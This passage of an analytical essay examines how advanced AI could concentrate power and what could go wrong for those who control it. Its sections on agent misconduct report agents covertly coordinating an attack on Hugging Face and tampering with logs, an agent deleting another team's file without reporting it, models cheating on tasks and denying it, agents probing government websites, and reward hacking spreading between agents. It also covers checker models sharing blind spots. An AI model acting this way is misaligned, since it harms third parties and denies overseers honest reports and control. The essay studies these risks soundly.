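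As these decisions add up, the state needs its citizens less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If it governs so badly that those taxes fall by half, it loses 40% of its revenue. If those taxes supplied only 10% of its revenue and taxes on AI companies supplied the other 90%, the same fall would cost it 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

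People could also lose control of the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need AI to understand them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. Voters and even politicians could end up unable to influence important decisions. This differs from concentration of power as defined earlier, because there may be no small group in charge. The result would be similar for ordinary citizens, since they could no longer check the decisions that governed them.

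Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions restrain one another, as when a government regulates companies. They reply that influence runs in both directions. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for everything on a state that no longer relied on them.

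The comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state with strong institutions can acquire oil income without losing its political freedoms. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would not need its citizens for this work, and no such state has ever existed.

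*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they also share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That could be wrong, because household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and mass unemployment could take away the customers whose money pays for AI. It might also anger voters while they still have the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could keep growing by serving AI systems instead of people, but that shift would have to happen before the loss of human customers halted investment.

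### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, is one of the few attempts to put numbers on the different routes to concentrated power. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

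Doubt about those assumptions lowers the figure. With a 50% chance that both hold, for example, this risk would be about 11.5%. Any chance of a takeover with less advanced AI, or with AI that its owners did not fully control, would add to that.

More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which the leader of an AI company acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, this is because officials at home would probably notice the company's growing strength and could step in.

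The numbers rest largely on personal judgement. They combine overall guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. Someone with different intuitions could get a very different total from the same model. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it comes with a reason that others can examine.

Recent events support part of that reason. Gunitsky reports that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A government could therefore interrupt a leading developer's business at short notice. The episode also fits nonplus's view that heads of government are the larger danger, because it shows how much control the executive branch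 already has over AI.

It is less clear that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful. Outsiders cannot test models that a developer keeps to itself, and if AI sped up research enough, a company's modest lead might become enormous in months. Someone who expects such rapid growth should rate the risk from companies higher than nonplus does. Someone who expects slower progress, or thinks officials will be well informed about what happens inside the companies, might rate it lower.

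### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against such scenarios in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A better model has an effect only once developers have turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations have rearranged their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

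They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Political outcomes depend partly on chance, which better reasoning cannot remove. If they are right, even a company with a brilliant model could not plan a takeover that was certain to succeed.

Armed forces can be slow to adopt AI. As a company commander in the US military, Jake Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid. People operate the equipment, most of it is not connected to the internet, and even today's "AI-enabled" drones need someone to launch them. The United States has more than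 two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad.

Replacing old equipment takes a long time even when better equipment exists. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns made horse cavalry obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler adds that a takeover requires many unlikely things to happen together, so showing that a superintelligence could overcome each obstacle separately is not enough.

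Steckler writes about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but a company trying to overpower a state would face most of the same obstacles. A head of government would face fewer, because the army already takes orders from the government. Slow adoption still helps in that case, because helicopter pilots and drone launch crews can refuse to take part as long as they are needed.

Officials have also resisted automated oversight. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler who replaced subordinates with AI would depend on the few engineers who maintained it, and would be unable to judge their work. Most autocracies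 would also have to rent their AI from abroad. For instance, OpenAI and Oracle, which are subject to American law, will operate the UAE's largest AI data centre. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that people were taking up AI much faster than earlier technologies, even in cautious professions such as medicine. ChatGPT's growth to 1.2 billion weekly users in less than four years supports this, although asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it command a tank. AI may also shorten the slow stages. An electric motor could not redesign a factory to make better use of electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system might work out how an organisation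 should change to use AI.

A ruler's dependence on engineers is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. In the earlier example, a plot usually went ahead if it needed 20 people but almost certainly failed if it needed 1,000. An engineer can do more damage to a ruler than a soldier can, but 20 engineers are much easier to watch and reward than a whole army.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing against a sudden takeover by a company, which would have to turn software into physical force before the government reacted. It is less convincing against a takeover by a head of government, who already has legal authority and an army. It hardly applies to gradual capture by an elite, or to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because both could happen at the pace at which organisations normally adopt technology. Slow adoption would give legislatures and courts more time to respond,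 but citizens might not notice how much influence they were losing if each step was small.

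## The dangers to those who control the system

The case for a single winner assumes that the owner of the best AI stays in charge of it, which might not happen. The system might not do what its owner intends, or rivals or the owner's government might act against it. The owner might also come to rely on it for so much that nobody else can check its work.

### Copies of one model

Suppose a government uses AI in ten departments, from tax collection to air defence, and any given model has a 1% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If all ten departments run copies of the same model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. If each department has its own model and the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is

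1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Sharing a model therefore makes failures rarer but much worse. A government can cope with a broken tax office for a week, but might not cope if the police, the army and the power grid failed on the same day. Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.

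Copies of a model don't always act alike, because they work on different tasks and read different things. In 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another and coordinated, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the 1,200 told a human what was happening, and only a handful considered it. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would be about 1 in 170,000 (0.99^1200). The agents evidently shared a strong tendency not to report, so adding more copies as lookouts would probably have helped very little.

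The agents may have picked up some of that tendency from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

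An owner can reduce this kind of contagion by stopping agents from reading one another's work. This is harder than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents did not work independently even though the company had meant them to.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A government could instead buy models from several developers. Even if they all used the same learning algorithm, each training run would produce different weights, and a bad update at one company would not affect the others. But the models would have learned from much of the same text, so they might share blind spots.

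*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often over 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Buying from different developers reduced shared mistakes only a little. On the first set, two models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different developers. Accuracy mattered more, since a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared its mistakes with other models over 5 points more often. A buyer who chooses the most accurate models therefore tends to get the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

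*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

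These are exam questions, and some have a tempting wrong answer that could also fool people. A shared misunderstanding of Colombian law is also very different from ten departments failing on the same day. Still, the results are evidence against treating a second developer's model as an independent second opinion.

Separately trained models share faults too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 21 of 22 models cheated on a cybersecurity benchmark. Detailed instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheaters would fail, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

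The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which may reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job. Every leading developer uses reinforcement learning, so they all have to deal with this problem.

### How often models cheat

Developers have had very different success in keeping their agents from cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it.

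The rate can also vary a lot between one company's models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. So models that use this training method share the fault, but how often it appears depends heavily on how a developer applies the method.

Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, could be a problem for someone running a government, since agents doing a million tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times. The rate in everyday work might be lower, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, but a good score in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier Astra model attempted forbidden attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

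Some of this has happened outside tests. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in ways it had not expected. According to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the agents reached public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC accounts or seen non-public data.

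*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce and its partners, describes how agents aggressively probed many government sites and made two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed. In one case agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, apparently just to look up school statistics. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the other attempt, on a Canadian archive, to OpenAI.

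The damage was small, but OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing, as Elliott and Huo (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*. In another case, Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's public health system in June, and that OpenAI learned of it only in August. An owner that finds out two months later does not have useful control of the system.

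### Why a lead attracts attack

Even a perfectly obedient system could endanger its owner. Thieves have a reason to steal the weights, and a country that expects its rival's AI to become unbeatable has a reason to act before that happens.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University, develops the second point. The argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid of the race.

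To be decisive, the technology would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The rival could not wait for the project to finish, because by then it would have no way to resist. It might attack data centres or chip factories early, with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not understand what is at stake, might not know about the project, or might believe it can win the race itself. The third may be true now, since the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If so, a sudden lead could be more dangerous for the leader than a close race, because it would remove the rival's hope of winning by ordinary means.

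They add two dangers. The owner might lose control of a system that is, by assumption, strong enough to defeat a superpower's military. If the owner kept control, the people running the project would have enormous power over their own country, so a president who ordered the project might end up depending on the officials or engineers who ran it.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. To see how this works, give a state 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if

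3p > 1 + p

which means that p must be above one half. Inspections that raise each side's confidence above that level would be enough to stop the race.

Cooperation becomes harder if being left behind scores −6 instead of 0, because p then has to be above seven-eighths and the inspections must be much more convincing. If a leader thinks that winning alone would be safe and glorious, and scores it at 4 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the rival does. The argument therefore works only on leaders who believe that winning is dangerous, and the leaders most eager to race are probably the least likely to believe it.

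Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. A project built on a general-purpose learner probably would not look so different, because the same data centre and much the same training method can produce a coding assistant or a system that designs weapons, and the most capable models of 2026 did not need unusually large training runs.

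### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from seeking dominance through AI. If a state made the attempt, its rivals would first try to spoil its training runs covertly. If that failed, they would turn to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally to physical strikes. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggested that states tell one another what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid false alarms.

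David Abecassis of MIRI replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Those conditions require each side to know which act will bring an attack, see that act coming, and believe that the attack would work.

AI fits none of these very well. AI models improve a little at a time, so no obvious event like a missile launch marks the point at which a lead becomes intolerable. Developers keep some of their best models private, so a rival might miss that point anyway. If AI research sped up sharply, the time to respond could shrink to a few months. Bombing a data centre leaves copies of the weights and the engineers' knowledge intact, so the attacker might gain only a delay.

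Seeing a threat that isn't there could be as dangerous as missing a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, either side might see a move there as an attempt to cut off the chips its AI depends on.

The proposal has one advantage over *The Manhattan Trap*, because it doesn't require rivals to sign an agreement. But both imply that a large lead puts the owner of the leading system at serious risk of attack.

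### Pressure from the owner's own government

An AI company has more to fear from its own government than from foreign airstrikes. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models. The order lasted less than a month, but officials would have a much stronger reason to intervene if a company had a much greater lead.

Governments might go beyond temporary restrictions. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay about companies overpowering nations, thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely than the outcome she describes. If the system's success led to nationalisation, the company's leaders would lose control of it, and the executive branch might decide which models the company can release and whose orders those models follow.

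The federal government has so far put little lasting pressure on the companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest ones signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors. Görgen points out that the auditors would report to a committee of each company's board and that no public authority would see the results. OpenAI faces a lawsuit under California's anti-hacking law over the attack on Hugging Face. With so few permanent federal rules, owners can't easily tell what would provoke another order like the one in June.

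### Who checks the work

As AI systems take on more work, people will need AI to check that work. Cotra writes that if one company's system, such as Claude, became much better than the rest, people might have to rely on that system to protect them from itself.

A checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong. A checker that independently catches nine in ten mistakes reduces that to 1%. But if the checker has the same blind spot for 60% of the mistakes, and catches nine in ten of the others, the share of tasks that are still wrong is

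10% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 6.4%

When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which suggests that people would have trouble supervising a very capable system with a weaker one.

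Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face faced this problem. They had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, as Axios reports. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with the record of what they did.

Cable and colleagues had evidence that was better in one respect, because it came from the records of a Portuguese web archive and a website-scanning service, neither of which OpenAI runs. An owner who wants to stay in control should therefore keep records that the AI cannot change and retain some staff who can still do the work themselves.

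Dependence is a risk even if the system works perfectly. When Anthropic switched off its two best models in June, its customers lost access even though they had no part in the dispute. A ministry that had replaced staff with those models would have had to wait for others to finish negotiating.

Cotra raises the more extreme possibility that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries no longer act as their controllers intend, they could cooperate against both governments, even if they have different goals. This would require much more than shared mistakes, because the systems would have to recognise a common interest and act on it secretly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate without telling anyone, but they came from one company and were working on the same test.

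### The case for a single system

One system may still be easier to look after than many. Its owner can assign the best security staff to protect a single set of weights and the best testers to check a single model. When they find a fault, one update corrects every copy.

Someone who uses many models needs to test each correction on every model, because the same instructions can improve some and make others worse. In Kouremetis's experiments with 22 models, the instructions that reduced cheating overall made four models cheat more.

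This argument is strong for faults that somebody has already found, but weaker for hidden ones. OpenAI had only its own models to look after, and that did not help it notice what its agents were doing. A single system is also easier to inspect only if its owner takes the time. According to New York Times reporting that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the attack on Hugging Face that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The employees were told the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

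An owner can get some of the benefits of both. A government could run one main model in all ten departments but install each update in one department first, check important decisions with a different developer's model, and keep air defence on a simpler system that people understand.

### Algorithm or deployment?

To see which of these dangers come from a general-purpose algorithm itself, imagine keeping the algorithm and changing only how people use it.

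Simultaneous failure and dependence come mainly from how AI is deployed. Ten departments with ten separately trained models would not all fail because of one bad update, and a ministry that had kept its staff could survive losing its supplier. Generality makes risky deployments more tempting, though, because a model that can do every job is usually the cheapest one to install everywhere. Drexler's separate AI services would not help much if they all ran on the same model.

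Cheating would not go away, because it comes from the training method and appears in models that different companies trained separately. However, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that a careful developer can suppress most of it. Shared factual mistakes would also remain. They may come more from the text that all the models were trained on than from the algorithm, in which case a new algorithm trained on the same text might repeat them.

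Those who control the system are more likely to be attacked if they alone have it. A general algorithm gives rivals more reason to attack than a narrow one would, because a lead in it could bring better weapons, hackers and spies all at once. But if the algorithm were public and several countries had models of similar strength, none of them would gain much by bombing another's data centres.

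## Whether few holders or many would be safer

Spreading AI among several holders may make attacks on them less tempting, but each extra holder could misuse the system, lose control of it or let it leak. Which arrangement is safer depends on what the AI can do and how well everyone else can respond when a holder does any of these things.

### The danger of wide access

The best-known argument for keeping dangerous technology in few hands comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

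Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. He then supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the same method. Governments would have to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and watch everyone, and Bostrom considers this the optimistic outcome.

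Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

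To apply this to AI, suppose one person in ten million would use a sufficiently capable model to kill on a huge scale. Among N users, the chance that there is at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^N

That is about 0.1% for 10,000 users and 63% for ten million. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 120 such people.

The argument holds only for capabilities that one person can use to cause a catastrophe before anyone can respond. If the same model helps defenders fix software or design vaccines in time, the number of users matters much less. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. That warning should be taken seriously, because a state that could detect and stop any individual could also stop any opposition party.

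Bostrom also describes cheaper protections against particular dangers. For example, governments could let only a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. AI companies do something similar when they sell access to a model, watch for abuse and keep its weights private.

### Room to slow down

The other argument for few holders is that a developer in a race loses ground if it stops to fix a safety problem and its competitors don't. Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level so that none becomes too powerful. This would be hard to do, and Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe.

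A single project would have no such competitors, at least within its own group of countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the idea of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If Western countries pooled their chips, the project might get further ahead of China and could then use some of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

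But China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects or blockading Taiwan. One large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several smaller ones. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Competition can also help safety, since rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could reduce the worst of the racing without a merger.

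The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract stronger and earlier attacks. Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to keep the weights away from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good, and that it is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put the risk at 50% could accept everything else they say and still prefer a centralised project, if they thought it would slow down. Forethought returned to the subject in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which considers a joint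 project between governments, but does not currently plan to continue that work.

### Who would stop the holder?

A single Western project would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would be closely tied to one government. Anyone who wanted to seize the technology would need to capture only one organisation. Forethought accepts that the founders could build in checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so later leaders could drop them more easily.

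In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, made a broader case for many holders in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work on the best models. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company should not have assumed the decision was its to make.

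He also argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge the experts, so he thinks more researchers should be able to study the most capable systems. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but a weaker one for giving everyone the models. Airlines are safe partly because outside investigators examine each crash, but also because nobody may carry passengers without a licence. Error correction also requires that people survive the errors, and Bostrom doubts that they would.

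Sam Altman has argued that fear of AI could concentrate power. In an August 2026 interview, he said that people frightened of losing control of AI might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Wheatley took this as a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more regulation.

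Altman has an obvious interest here, since he runs one of the few companies in question, OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, and regulation could slow it down. He also sounded less opposed to regulation a few weeks later. He named losing control of AI and concentrating power as the two dangers to avoid, with a "narrow middle path" between them (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*), and he welcomed a federal safety framework (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). His point about fear is still fair, because governments have often kept powers they gained in emergencies.

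A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Say that the head of any leading developer has a 5% chance of trying to seize power. If there is one developer and nobody can stop it, the risk is 5%. With five developers, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 22.6%

Five developers are therefore safer than one only if the others, or the public, defeat more than about 78% of attempts. Rivals with equally good AI might well notice a plot to rig an election and have months to expose it, but they might have no time to respond to an engineered virus. So it is reasonable to want many holders of most AI capabilities and very few holders of some. This is difficult to arrange because a general-purpose learner tends to produce both kinds of capability in the same model.

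### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this difficulty in April 2026, when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, its skill at finding them was a direct result of its general ability to understand and change complicated programs. Anthropic therefore could not simply remove the model's hacking ability without affecting its programming ability.

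Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside launch partners received access, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

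OpenAI was already close to Anthropic. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared the two companies' models on simulated attacks against small, undefended networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos was also the first model to complete a second attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic was still ahead, but its lead was too small for its restrictions alone to keep such skills scarce.

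In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards added so that the public could use it. On 12 June the US government issued an order that led the company to switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do such work just as well.

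The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 eighteen days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only to organisations the government approved. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the controls. OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch".

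In November, Anthropic still reserved its newest Mythos model for vetted security teams and life scientists, but an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could already turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

The head start was probably worth having, though the number of flaws found does not show how many their owners fixed. Anthropic said that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part. The restriction also left out most defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, but about 200 had them. Several of those were among the world's richest companies, and some sell security products. A restriction like this can allow months for repairs, but it gives whoever controls access a lot of power over who gets protected. In this case, the government soon shared that control.

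### What each remedy would fix, and what it would cost

A developer with a large lead is most dangerous if it keeps its best model to itself, the model obeys whoever runs the company, and nobody else can check or replace it. Different remedies address different ones of these conditions.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would prevent exclusive access. But under a strict version of this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview internally without also offering it to hackers. It could have sold a version with safeguards, as it later did with Fable, but its staff would still have had a better model than the public. A company could also set a price that nobody would pay. Forethought therefore suggests requiring cheap access to models close to the best.

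**Sharing weights with competitors.** Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the estimated pace of recent years, a factor of ten is about 15 months of algorithmic progress, so the rule would hardly affect today's leaders, who are only months apart. It would matter if automating research made progress nine times as fast, because 15 months of progress would then take less than two months. However, the rule would also leave more organisations holding weights worth stealing.

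**Models that put the law first.** Cotra's other proposal is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing what they obey. This would make both a corporate plot and a president's unlawful orders harder to carry out, without giving dangerous skills to anyone new. But laws can be vague, a model might wrongly refuse a legitimate order, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law. Outsiders would also need a reliable way to detect hidden loyalties. Cotra says both proposals need a third party to verify compliance.

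Independent institutions such as courts, legislatures, universities and safety institutes could have their own access to the best models, so that no company or president had exclusive use of them. If ten institutions held the weights and each had a 2% chance a year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 18%. Letting them query the models without holding the weights would avoid most of this risk, but the developer could then cut them off unless the law forbade it.

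**Competition law.** Authorities can block takeovers and break up monopolies, which would give customers other suppliers to choose from. But the process is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025. At METR's current estimate, AI time horizons would double about 16 times in that much time. Competition law can also discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down together, which safety might require.

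**Open weights.** Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither its developer nor a government can switch off their copies. This would protect customers from another shutdown like the one in June, but a developer that discovers a dangerous skill after release cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Wheatley reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release weights, while Anthropic has never released its own. Open weights also don't give others access to a better model that the leading developer keeps private, or change who owns the chips.

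**Public compute.** Konwinski wants a research commons, paid for with public and charitable money, in which scientists from many institutions share computing power and access to the best models. This would make researchers less dependent on a few companies. He admits that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would encourage new ideas. He may be too optimistic, because some of the most valuable methods only prove useful at large scale. Matching even 1% of the $660 billion that the five largest US technology firms may invest this year would take $6.6 billion, and the government funding the commons would gain influence over the research.

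Law-following models and outside verification look like the best place to start, because they restrain the people in charge without giving more people the means to cause a disaster. They would be useful with one project or ten. The case for open weights is weakest for the few skills that defenders cannot yet counter, and much stronger for everything else.

### What the rules of 2026 cover

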